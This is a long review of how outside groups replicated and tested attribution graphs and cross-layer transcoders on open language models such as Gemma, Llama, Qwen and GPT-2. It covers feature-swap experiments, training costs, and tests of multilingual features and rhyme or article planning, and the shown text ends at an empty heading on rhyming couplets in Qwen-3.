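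For the 2026 study, Birardi and Paulo made a graph for a city in each of the 50 US states and tried all 2,450 swaps between ordered pairs of different states. In each swap, they suppressed the features labelled for the first state's facts and amplified those for the second. They counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the second state's capital. They applied the same procedure to three other kinds of two-step fact. As a control, they drew random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer.

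| Two-step fact | Swaps | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A second control used the most influential features in each graph, whatever their meaning, and succeeded in 4.2% of swaps on the state capitals. The results therefore depend on choosing features with the right meaning. The original demonstration lacked this control. Success fell to 18.9% on paintings, so a result on capitals may not hold for other facts. Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether their labels, the graphs or the CLT caused the weaker results.

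The success rates are best cases. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations of city, state and capital features, and if the default strength failed, they searched for one that worked. They ran a similar search for the random control, so the comparison is still fair, but a researcher who fixed one combination and strength in advance would succeed less often. Almost half of the successes came at strengths near 2.4 and another 40% near 6.9, both well below the default of 20. The scoring is also lenient. In one published example, a swap from Indiana to Minnesota counts as a success because the model produces "St", the start of Saint Paul.

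The 72.8% rate is limited evidence of two-step inference because the swaps could include features for the capital itself, such as those that promote the word "Austin". Amplifying these would change the answer even in a model that had only memorised pairs of cities and capitals. State and capital features were the most effective ones to change, and the overall rate does not separate the two. It confirms that features with these meanings control the answer, but not that the model works out the state first.

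In a comparison closer to the original experiment, Birardi and Paulo used the human-made group labels from the public Dallas graph to redirect the other 49 states' prompts to Austin. This worked for 38 of the 49, compared with 40 using the automatic labels and none using random features, so the Dallas features are evidently not specific to one prompt. Redirecting prompts to the capitals of some states, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, rarely worked. Gemma-2-2B often doesn't rank those capitals first even without intervention, so these failures may come from gaps in its knowledge.

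They found that in three of the four kinds of fact, intervening on random features suppressed the original answer more than intervening on the labelled ones did, although the random interventions did not move the model towards any particular alternative. Weakening an output is therefore poor evidence that a researcher has found the right features. The Spanish result is stronger evidence because the model went on to write sensible English on the same topic, but a test that only switches features off still needs a random control.

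### Shared features in models trained on five languages

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about language more broadly in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained their own language models and CLTs, and used circuit-tracer to build the graphs. Their models cover English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and the share of English in their training text ranges from 20% to 90%. Another four are smaller, with 4 layers. They also trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B to check their results on a model they hadn't trained.

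They gave each feature a multilingual score:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here *p_l(f)* is the proportion of the feature's active text samples that are in language *l*. A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, one that responds equally to two languages scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. The researchers computed the score on 600,000 short samples balanced across the languages, and on the 100 samples that activated each feature most.

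In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This is the arrangement Anthropic proposed for Haiku, with shared concepts in the middle and separate languages at the two ends. Llama-3.2-1B had the same pattern apart from a jump in its last layer, which Harrasse and colleagues attribute to the training of the CLT. The 4-layer models did not show the pattern, so it may require a minimum depth. It also appeared in a 12-layer model trained on the other four languages without English, so the shared space cannot simply be English.

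Harrasse and colleagues' evidence is weaker on language switching. They set the late-layer features of one language to zero and added those of another, using activations from a translated prompt. The correct word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but getting it to first place usually required changing more features or searching over strengths. They give no overall success rate and no comparison with random features. Their result is in the same direction as the Spanish demonstration, but it suggests that a clean switch takes more adjustment than one successful example implies.

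They also studied a task much like Anthropic's "opposite of small". The model whose training data was 90% English failed to give the opposite of "men" in Arabic, and its graph lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in most other languages. Adding that group produced the correct answer. In other failures the group was present but weak, and the model copied "men" from the prompt. They corrected every failure they examined by strengthening the group and weakening the copying features, using strengths they found by trying values up to 30. These models evidently have features shared across languages, but those features do not work equally well in every language.

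### Edited facts

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University look for the features behind a fact in another way. They use an existing editing technique to change the fact in the model's parameters, so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. They then compare the attribution graphs from before and after the edit, using the smaller open CLT for Gemma-2-2B. Features that disappear should belong to the old answer, and those that appear to the new one.

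Across 500 edits, the raw comparison was almost useless because it counted an average of 94.4% of the features in the new graph as having appeared. Friedman and Song therefore kept only features that changed more than they did on related prompts whose answers the edit should not have affected, which reduced the share to 14.0%. In the Eiffel Tower example, the features that appeared covered knowledge related to Rome as well as the word itself, including Roman antiquity, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy.

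They tested the features causally on 24 edits by altering groups of them in the unedited model. The top 5% of features that appeared raised the new answer's score by 9.98 logits, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of the most influential features in the graph. The two sets suppressed the old answer about equally (−42.4 against −41.3). With the filter applied, the simple influence ranking suppressed it more (−35.3 against −24.8).

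Friedman and Song measured changes in score, not how often the answer changed, so they have no success rate to compare with the 72.8% for state capitals. The study supports the general claim that CLT features can carry the content of a fact, but it does not test the claim about intermediate steps because its facts involve only one step. The CLT also became less reliable after an edit, and its replacement score on the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3.

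### Facts that depend on the year

Only one of these studies runs the same causal test on Gemma, Llama and Qwen. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (University of New South Wales, 2026) asked Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-3-4B questions whose answers change over time, such as who won a music award in 2024. They used existing PLTs and, from graphs of questions about sport, politics and culture, extracted the features that were active on the year regardless of which year it was. They found 31 in Gemma-2-2B, mostly in layers 4 to 7, with descriptions such as "years starting with the number 20".

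They suppressed these features on 100 questions not used to build the graphs. If the features determine which year the model answers for, suppressing them should make it fall back on the answer it gives to "who recently won". Gemma-2-2B did shift that way. For 2020, the probability of the "recent" answer minus that of the dated answer moved from −0.052 to +0.035. Suppressing 31 random features left the difference at −0.048. The difference also became positive in each of the other four years tested.

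The control was much less clean in the other two models. The table gives F1 scores for the 2020 questions. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | No change | Year features suppressed | Random features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.908 | 0.381 | 0.736 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.988 | 0.496 | 0.003 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.896 | 0.404 | 0.475 |

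In Llama-3.2-1B, the random features did far more damage than the year features, so the control gives little evidence about whether the year features have a special role. In Qwen-3-4B, the two sets did similar damage, and for 2022 the random features did slightly more. Suppressing the year features in Qwen-3-4B also cut its score on school mathematics problems from 0.515 to 0.310, while Gemma-2-2B's score did not fall. Govindan and colleagues describe the results as similar across the three models, but their controls support a specific effect only in Gemma-2-2B. The average replacement score was 0.73 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.60 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.46 for Qwen-3-4B, so poorer transcoders may explain part of the difference.

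Adding a year worked less well than removing one. Govindan and colleagues amplified about 40 features for a chosen year while the models answered questions that asked only about the most recent winner. In Gemma-2-2B, the F1 score for the 2020 answer rose from 0.071 to 0.177, compared with 0.351 when the question named the year. The score for 2024 rose from 0.081 to 0.093, and in Qwen-3-4B the same approach had almost no effect.

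## Building the method again: Goodfire, EleutherAI and later libraries

Most of the experiments described so far used circuit-tracer, or transcoders that its developers had trained. A few groups have instead built their own versions from Anthropic's published description. They have trained CLTs for models of up to 8 billion parameters, and these imitate the original model almost as accurately as Anthropic's CLT does. But several of these groups had help from Anthropic, and their CLTs have far fewer features than the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

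### Goodfire's test on a known mechanism

Researchers usually draw attribution graphs to explain something they don't yet understand, so they have no known answer to check the graphs against. Goodfire, an interpretability company, avoided this problem in June 2025 by choosing a task that other researchers had already explained. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, it examined how GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation.

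Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, had found that the model's last few MLPs raise the probability of end years later than the start year. (Hanna later co-developed circuit-tracer.) Individual neurons in those MLPs suppress the years before the start year and promote the years after it. The 2023 study experimented on the model itself and used no transcoders, so CLT errors could not have affected its results. The task also suits circuit tracing because MLPs do much of the computation, and circuit tracing doesn't explain attention patterns.

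Goodfire trained a CLT with 49,152 features in each layer, or 589,824 in total, on 100 million tokens of web text. It used a simpler activation function than Anthropic's, one that sets negative values to zero and has no learned threshold. On average, 79 features were active per token. The token accuracy was 59%, which is presumably how often the replacement model and GPT-2 made the same prediction. Goodfire considers this consistent with Anthropic's results. Ameisen and colleagues reported about 50%, but for a different model and only on tokens that were hard for the model to predict. Goodfire doesn't state which tokens it counted, so the higher figure doesn't show that its CLT is better.

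Goodfire also wrote its own code for building and pruning the graph and took only the viewer from Anthropic, so its test doesn't depend on circuit-tracer.

The graph was for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Most of its features lay on paths from the "11" to the final position, as they should if the model compares possible end years with the start year. For each of the ten most likely next tokens, Goodfire selected the 16 features with the strongest direct effect. It then calculated how much each selected feature promotes each possible end year *t*:

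$$\text{effect}(f,t) = \Big(a_f \sum_{i=\ell}^{12} W_{dec,f}^{\ell \to i}\Big) \cdot u_t$$

Here *a_f* is the feature's activation, the *W* terms are the vectors it writes to its own layer ℓ and to every later layer, and *u_t* is the vector the model uses to convert the final residual stream into a score for *t*. Goodfire repeated the calculation for about 100 start years. This gave each feature a grid of start years against end years, which Goodfire could compare with the neuron grids in the 2023 study.

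### Greater-than features, narrow features and an odd/even feature

The table describes six of the features that Goodfire picked out by hand as especially clear or interesting.

| Feature | Start years for which it has an effect | End years it promotes | Text on which it is most active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 | Later years in passages full of dates |
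| 407684 | Nearly all | Above about 15 | Just before the largest number in a series, including prices and percentages |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 | Just before larger numbers in a series |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 | Just before numbers under 30 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | The same low range | Just before numbers under 31 |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years | Between the halves of pairs such as "pros and cons" |

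The first two features were among the most influential, and they help with the prompt about 1711. Feature 425104 also responded to a later date in Roman numerals, so it doesn't just detect digits. But neither feature compares two numbers the way the neurons in the 2023 study do. Feature 425104 promotes 62 whether the war began in 1711 or in 1790. This helps when the start year is early but hurts when it is late, so other features must correct it for late years. A graph of one prompt about 1711 can't show which features those are.

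By contrast, features 461858 and 349410 resemble entries in a lookup table, each covering only one or a few start years. Goodfire suggests that many similar features exist for other years and notes that Anthropic found comparable ones when it studied addition. In the joint review of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues say the features are probably this narrow because the transcoder was trained to keep few features active. If so, GPT-2 may use a more general mechanism than the graph shows.

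Some features had no obvious connection to the task. Feature 402486 ranked 14th of 137 features by influence, even though it promotes low numbers, which are mostly wrong here. Another feature favours multiples of five, and a third promotes numbers ending in 2 after numbers ending in 1, as in a numbered list. The odd/even feature, 399423, was the sixth most influential of 146 for the answer "20", although whether a year is odd or even has no bearing on whether it comes after 1711. Goodfire interprets this feature as a general representation of opposites because it is also active on the "and" of "pros and cons" and the "or" of "right or wrong". That may be right, but a feature with two unrelated uses could produce the same activations, and Goodfire reports no experiment that distinguishes these explanations.

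For many features, the text that activated them most didn't match their effect on the output. The examples for feature 425104 suggest that it picks out the latest year in a passage, but its grid shows that it promotes large numbers almost regardless of the start year. Feature 349410 affects the output only for the start year 11, but its examples contain a wide range of numbers. Goodfire doesn't know why these mismatches occur, but it suggests two possible reasons. The calculation treats each feature in isolation, whereas features interact in the full model, and a method designed for neurons may not suit CLT features, which write to many layers.

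Examples alone can therefore mislead users of Neuronpedia's explorer. Someone who read only the examples for feature 425104 would probably call it a greater-than feature of the kind found in 2023.

Goodfire's test supports the method, because a single graph led the researchers to features that clearly concern the size of numbers, without the long series of experiments that the original study needed. But the graph also contained irrelevant features, and the results were less clean than those from 2023. This may be partly because Goodfire selected its features on one prompt, while Hanna and colleagues had combined results from many. Goodfire also reports no interventions, so its results show which years the features would promote, but not how much GPT-2 relies on those features.

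### EleutherAI's libraries and the joint comparison

EleutherAI wrote two libraries: Attribute, which computes attribution graphs, and clt-training, which trains CLTs. In June 2025, Lin reported that EleutherAI had uploaded a graph of Gelu-4L, a small four-layer model, to Neuronpedia. EleutherAI designed clt-training for groups with few GPUs. The library runs the language model during training and uses the activations immediately instead of storing them. As a result, it can't follow the standard practice of shuffling tokens from different texts. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that skipping the shuffling made training less stable but had little effect on the finished transcoder.

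For that review, four teams split the work of training and testing eleven types of transcoder, according to Lin. They ran most comparisons on GPT-2 Small, training each transcoder on 100 million tokens and measuring replacement scores on 260 prompts.

They also gave the designs roughly equal numbers of parameters, so the PLTs had four times as many features as the CLTs (131,072 per layer, compared with 32,768). A PLT feature needs two vectors, one to read and one to write, so the PLTs had about 3.1 million vectors in total. A CLT feature in a 12-layer model needs one vector to read and an average of 6.5 to write, so the CLTs had about 2.9 million.

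Even so, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores for the same number of active features, including on Llama-3.2-1B, which agrees with Anthropic's original finding. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also found that CLT graphs needed fewer features than PLT graphs to account for a given share of the influence on the output. However, Lindsey and colleagues stress that PLTs were not dramatically worse, which is reassuring for the many open studies that had only PLTs.

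CLTs take much more compute to train, so the teams looked for designs that needed less compute but had the same benefits. One was the skip transcoder, a PLT with an extra linear connection from its input to its output. This connection handles the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, and the features handle the rest. Skip transcoders approximated GPT-2's MLPs more accurately than ordinary PLTs did, but their replacement scores were generally no better. Lindsey and colleagues think the extra connection passes on errors from earlier layers and so increases their effect later in the model.

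That result may not hold for other models. On Llama-3.2-1B, skip connections helped overall, though less than CLTs did. McDougall and colleagues also found them helpful in Gemma 3 1B, for both PLTs and CLTs. But they tested only one prompt, and they measured how few features could account for the influence on the output rather than the replacement score.

In the incremental CLT, a second design that uses fewer resources, features from different layers share the vectors that write to a given layer. It performed about as well as a PLT of the same size. With a skip connection added, it performed close to a full CLT, a result the teams were still investigating.

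In another experiment, the teams tried to improve a finished skip transcoder for GPT-2. Training normally rewards a transcoder for imitating each MLP, not for making the whole replacement model produce the right output. The teams therefore trained the transcoder further with an added penalty for KL divergence, which measures how much the replacement model's predicted probabilities differ from GPT-2's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, and the error in imitating the MLPs rose slightly, from 0.226 to 0.230.

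One possible explanation is that the transcoders learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which would improve the final prediction without making the individual steps more faithful. Whatever the cause, a replacement model can predict the right token more often while its graph explains less. Goodfire's 59% is therefore weak evidence of how much of its graph a reader could trust. Draye, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) tried optimising the replacement score directly in *CLT-Forge* and got unstable, noisy results, so that doesn't seem to be an easy solution either.

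The joint review also notes that analysts can get a small graph either by training a transcoder with few active features or by pruning more heavily afterwards, but that a mixture worked best. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

### The participants' verdict

According to the joint review, the replications have reproduced many of the original attribution graph paper's findings. The review describes the graphs as "generally sensible", with "some uninterpretable components and missing pieces", and adds that small models often have less interesting mechanisms than Haiku.

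This verdict came from people involved in the work. Hanna and Ameisen, two of circuit-tracer's developers, wrote that part of the review with Owen Lewis, who had worked on Goodfire's replication. Eighteen people signed the full review: seven from Goodfire, five from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and two each from EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and Decode Research. Four of them (Lindsey, Ameisen, Joshua Batson and Callum McDougall) had co-written the original papers.

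"Many" also seems too strong given the review's examples. The Haiku paper lists ten investigations, and two of the review's examples from open models correspond to them: the Dallas prompt and a graph for the opposite of "petit" in French. The clause-boundary and greater-than results are for tasks the Haiku paper did not cover. No example deals with refusals, invented answers, unfaithful reasoning or hidden goals. In August 2025, there was therefore much stronger evidence that other groups could build the method and get sensible graphs than that Anthropic's most striking findings held in other models.

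In the remaining example, on spelling, the teams found features for properties such as beginning with "A" or containing an "i", especially in prompts about acronyms and rhymes. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models seemed to combine features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with others specific to "-ent". Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the models combine several approximate rules or the transcoder had split one feature into pieces. The same doubt applies to Goodfire's narrow number features. Lindsey and colleagues also report that in many graphs the error nodes were too prevalent for them to trace the important paths.

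### Why cross-layer transcoders are expensive

A CLT feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer that it writes to. In a model with *L* layers, features in the first layer need *L* of them, features in the second need *L* − 1, and so on. The number of decoder matrices is therefore

$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

which grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and needs 78 matrices. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 and needs 136, while Qwen3-8B has 36 and needs 666. PLTs need only one per layer.

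Draye and colleagues give the example of Llama-3.2-1B with 98,304 features per layer. Each decoder vector has 2,048 numbers, so the decoders contain 136 × 98,304 × 2,048, or about 27.4 billion, parameters. The encoders add another 3.2 billion. PLTs with the same number of features would have 6.4 billion parameters in total, and the language model itself has a little over 1 billion.

Training the CLT takes several times more memory than storing it. At 16-bit precision, its 27.4 billion parameters take up about 55 GB. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, and Lindsey and colleagues found that training became unstable unless these stayed at 32-bit precision. The averages add about 219 GB, and an H100 GPU has 80 GB, so researchers must split the CLT across several GPUs that exchange data at every step. With PLTs, they can instead train a few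 layers at a time.

The training data is also hard to store. For each token, a CLT needs the input and output of every MLP in the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, that means 16 layers, two vectors per layer, 2,048 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number, or about 131 kilobytes per token. Storing the activations for 1 billion tokens would take more than 130 TB. Cloud services can hold that much, but they charge heavily for moving it elsewhere, so the GPUs would have to be in the cloud too. Most groups instead keep a smaller buffer that they constantly refill or, like EleutherAI, store nothing.

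Even for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues used specialised code that skips inactive features, and started from the weights of transcoders they had already trained on single layers.

### CLT-Forge and a CLT for an 8-billion-parameter model

CLT-Forge, a library that appeared in March 2026, covers the whole process, from collecting activations to labelling features and viewing graphs. Draye and colleagues describe it as the first unified open-source framework for CLTs. Other training libraries, including EleutherAI's, and finished open CLTs already existed, but CLT-Forge let university groups do everything with one set of tools.

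The library mainly saves storage. It rounds the activations to fewer bits, with a separate scale for each layer, and then applies ordinary file compression. Draye and colleagues estimate that this reduces the data for 300 million tokens of Llama-3.2-1B from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. (The calculation above would give 39 TB before compression.) The accuracy of the activations fell by 2% to 3%, and the CLT's accuracy by a similar amount.

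With eight 80 GB GPUs, they could fit a CLT with about 1.5 million features for Llama-3.2-1B. The training run they describe in full was somewhat smaller. It trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer, about 1.05 million in total, on 307 million tokens, and took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or about 141 GPU-hours. A CLT for GPT-2 Small took just over 5 hours on the same hardware. These times are consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' estimate of 210 GPU-hours for a larger CLT on Gemma 2 2B.

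For GPT-2, Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. They give no replacement score for Llama-3.2-1B. They used simple prompts, such as asking for the opposite of "large", so the figures aren't comparable with scores on a more varied set. Their example graph for that prompt has a replacement score of 0.77.

CLT-Forge relies on circuit-tracer to compute graphs and run interventions, so it is only a partial rebuild. Several of its developers also worked on the multilingual study, in which Harrasse and colleagues thank Michael Hanna for advice on training CLTs and EleutherAI for computing power. Most of the open CLTs therefore draw on the experience of a small community, and a group working only from the papers might have had more trouble.

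The ByteDance study of November 2026 is a better test of that because none of its authors had worked on the original papers or the joint review. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with 32,768 features per layer for Qwen3-8B, using 3.2 billion tokens. Each CLT has about 89 billion decoder parameters, ten times as many as the model itself has.

Zhuo and colleagues had trouble with JumpReLU, the activation function that Anthropic used. JumpReLU controls the number of active features only indirectly, through a penalty whose strength researchers have to find by trial and error. They aimed for 360 active features per token but got 452, and 41.2% of the features were dead, meaning they had stopped responding to anything. With TopK, which sets the number of active features directly, about 3% were dead. The reconstruction error was 32.2% with JumpReLU and 27.1% with the best version of TopK.

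The joint review had instead found that JumpReLU gave the best CLTs on GPT-2. Zhuo and colleagues used Google DeepMind's form of the penalty rather than Anthropic's, so they did not test Anthropic's exact recipe. Both groups warn that JumpReLU needs careful tuning. Anthropic's published advice was evidently enough for others to train a working CLT, though they still had to search extensively for good settings.

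Zhuo and colleagues' own improvement allows each token's 360 active features to be divided unevenly among the layers. With ten features per layer, the reconstruction error exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19 but was below 4% in the last layer. Their version used about 14 features in layer 16 and, on average, fewer than one in the last layer. The average replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617 on the same 100 prompts. JumpReLU scored 0.589 despite its larger reconstruction error, probably because it had more active features.

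They also tested BatchTopK, which shares a fixed number of active features among all the tokens in a training batch. A user who traces a single prompt has no such batch, so the researchers replaced the rule with fixed thresholds after training. The reconstruction error then rose from 27.0% to 29.0%. *decode clt*, Decode Research's training library, similarly recommends training with BatchTopK and then converting the result to JumpReLU, so it is best to measure the quality of a CLT trained this way after the conversion.

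The reconstruction errors of these CLTs are not far from those of Anthropic's:

| Model | CLT trained by | Total features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Draye and colleagues | 0.29 million | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Draye and colleagues | 1.05 million | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhuo and colleagues | 1.18 million | 27.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 30 million | 21.7% |

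The table can't be used to rank the CLTs because the models, texts and numbers of active features differ. It suggests that outside groups can imitate a small or medium-sized model about as well as Anthropic imitated Haiku, but it doesn't show that their features are equally specific. A CLT with 30 million features can have separate ones for many names and facts that a CLT with 1 million would have to leave out or combine.

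Closing that gap would take a lot of compute. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of features reduced the reconstruction error by only about 11%. If the trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. They sped up training by processing only the active features, which cut the time for a step on 128 GPUs from 1.03 seconds to 0.36. If each step covers 8,192 tokens, a full run would take about 39 hours instead of 111. Training still required too much compute for them to try larger CLTs.

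Replacement models built without transcoders might take less compute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes models that keep only the original model's most active neurons and add small learned corrections. These models' predictions were considerably closer to the original's than those of transcoders with similar reconstruction errors. But closer predictions don't guarantee a higher replacement score, as the joint review's fine-tuning experiment showed for GPT-2.

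## Rhyme planning tested on Gemma-2 and Qwen-3, August 2025 to April 2026

In its rhyming study, Anthropic claimed that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a rhyme word before it starts the line, and that this representation shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. Two groups then looked for the same behaviour in smaller open models and found little sign that these models choose the earlier words in a line to fit its rhyme, although Qwen-3-14B does adjust a word to suit the one that immediately follows.

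### The "grab it" couplet on Gemma-2-2B

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the opening line that Anthropic had used. They used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google DeepMind had trained on the model's MLP outputs. Unlike a transcoder, an SAE of this kind reconstructs an MLP's output from that same output, so its features show what the MLP produced but not how the MLP computed it. The study also used no attribution graphs, so it tests Anthropic's claim about planning but not the tracing method.

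Nainani and colleagues say that a feature plans for a later word only if it meets two criteria:

- Future-token encoding: the later word is among the tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes most.
- Precursor influence: subtracting a multiple of that vector at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one word on the way to the later word, and removes the later word from the text.

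A 100-token text would give more than 40 million combinations of layer, feature and position to test. So the researchers first found a smaller set, usually 20,000 to 30,000, that could recover at least 60% of the original prediction when they switched off everything else. They then suppressed these in groups of about 50, where all the features in a group promoted the same later word.

The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B continued the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The couplet rhymes, but no group of features met both criteria at any point in the line. Among the features behind "habit", Nainani and colleagues found some that responded to sounds such as "et" and others that responded to words of compulsion, such as "must". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Their working hypothesis is that the model improvised, combining sound and theme when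 it reached the end of the line.

The test covered only one couplet, and its criteria would miss some kinds of plan. For example, a feature for a rhyming sound would fail unless "habit" was among its top tokens. The SAEs also came from the pretrained model, so they may fit the instruction-tuned version less well. The result is good evidence that Gemma-2-2B had no easily detectable "habit" feature that worked like the "rabbit" features in Haiku, but weaker evidence that the model had no plan of any kind.

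### Mixed results on programming tasks

Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. They set aside cases where the later word was already in the prompt or where suppressing a feature produced nonsense. They found no clear rule for which tasks involved planning.

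In one task, the model had to write Python code to sort pairs of subjects and marks by the mark. The correct code has a comma after the name of the list, followed by a sorting rule that contains "1", the index of the second item in a pair. Features promoting "1" were already active when the model wrote the comma. When these features were suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared.

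Another example suggests that the criteria are too loose. The task was to compute the *n*th tetrahedral number, and the correct formula includes (*n* + 2). Nainani and colleagues trace a plan for the "2" back to a first-layer feature on the word "find", the 18th token of the prompt. In their prompt format, "find" comes straight after "Write a function to", before the problem is specified. A language model processes text from left to right, so the feature can't have held a plan for the formula, yet it passed both tests. Some of the other planning cases may be false positives too.

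The pretrained version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It sometimes seemed to plan for the wrong token. For example, on the tetrahedral task, suppressing features for a minus sign led it to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning instead of creating it. But the planning tasks may have been harder. The instruction-tuned model's perfect score on both sets is uninformative because the researchers chose only tasks it could solve.

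### A stricter definition of planning

Hanna and Ameisen presented the most detailed study of planning in open models at the ICLR conference in April 2026. They object to earlier work that trained a probe (a small classifier) to predict later text from a model's activations and counted success as evidence of planning. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass this test without planning.

Hanna and Ameisen demonstrated the problem with stories in which the model had to introduce an animal in its next sentence. For some models, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. They then replaced the activations at that position with those from a different story. The model switched to the other story's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, so the information the probe found mostly didn't determine the choice.

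Their own definition requires causal evidence. Given an input of *n* tokens, a model is planning if it has an internal representation of a token or concept *t* that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* > 1.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to output a context that licenses *t*, meaning one that prepares for it.

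Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", and an Austin feature is already active at "Texas". If removing the feature stops the model from writing "Austin", the model has planned forward. It has planned backward only if the feature also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was.

Nainani and colleagues required only that suppressing a feature change the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen required those words to suit the planned word, and their couplet results show how much this requirement matters. An earlier version of their study, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, used the same definition and reached the same conclusion about couplets.

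### Choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using circuit-tracer and its per-layer transcoders. In the main task, the models completed descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", so the model must output "an" before the noun that requires it. The dataset has 458 descriptions, and 105 of them need "an". Each prompt started with a completed example, such as one ending in "a biologist", to show the model the format.

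In the graph for Qwen-3-14B, features related to accounting are active at the final "is". They activate features that promote the beginning of "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". "An" comes one position after "is" and "accountant" comes two positions after it, so the planning distance *k* is 2, the shortest that the definition allows.

All the models produced "a" on more than 80% of the prompts that needed it. The two smallest always chose "a", even when the prompt needed "an". Recall of "an" rose steadily in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80% at 14 billion.

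The smaller models could fail even when they were able to work out the answer. In a similar task, the prompt was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the model had to choose between "is" and "are". Smaller models wrote phrases like "are 1 dog". They did the subtraction correctly but did not use the result to choose the verb.

To test the graphs, Hanna and Ameisen changed the strength of planning features, which they defined as features active at "is" that either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in at least five of their ten top-activating passages. They set these features to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly, and multiplied them by five on prompts it had got wrong. Zeroing them made "an" less likely where it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much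 effect on prompts where "a" was correct. This fits the idea that "a" is the default and a model needs a planned word only to override it.

They compared this with the same number of features chosen at random from those active at the same position. Zeroing random features occasionally did some harm, but boosting them didn't help.

To test the simpler explanation that the accounting features promote "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, leaving only direct effects on the output. The effects were much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, as the graph indicates. Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, which would require no plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found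 the same kind of mechanism.

The middle-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, seem to have an incomplete version of the mechanism. They had far fewer active planning features when they wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an". The two smallest models rarely had any, while the largest had many in both cases.

The result holds less well in Spanish and Chinese. In Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la", recall of "la" never rose above 60%. The models had few planning features for this task, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, the measure word between a number and a noun depends on the noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen swapped planning features between ten sentences and got the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, with larger models generally doing better. Direct effects alone were about half as large,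 so the evidence for an intermediate step is weaker than in English.

Hanna and Ameisen also boosted the English planning features while the models continued simple children's stories. The models often produced the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The researchers take this as more evidence that the features don't promote the article directly. The result also suggests that the backward step works only where the sentence already calls for an article, so the mechanism is probably narrow.

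### Rhyming couplets in Qwen-3

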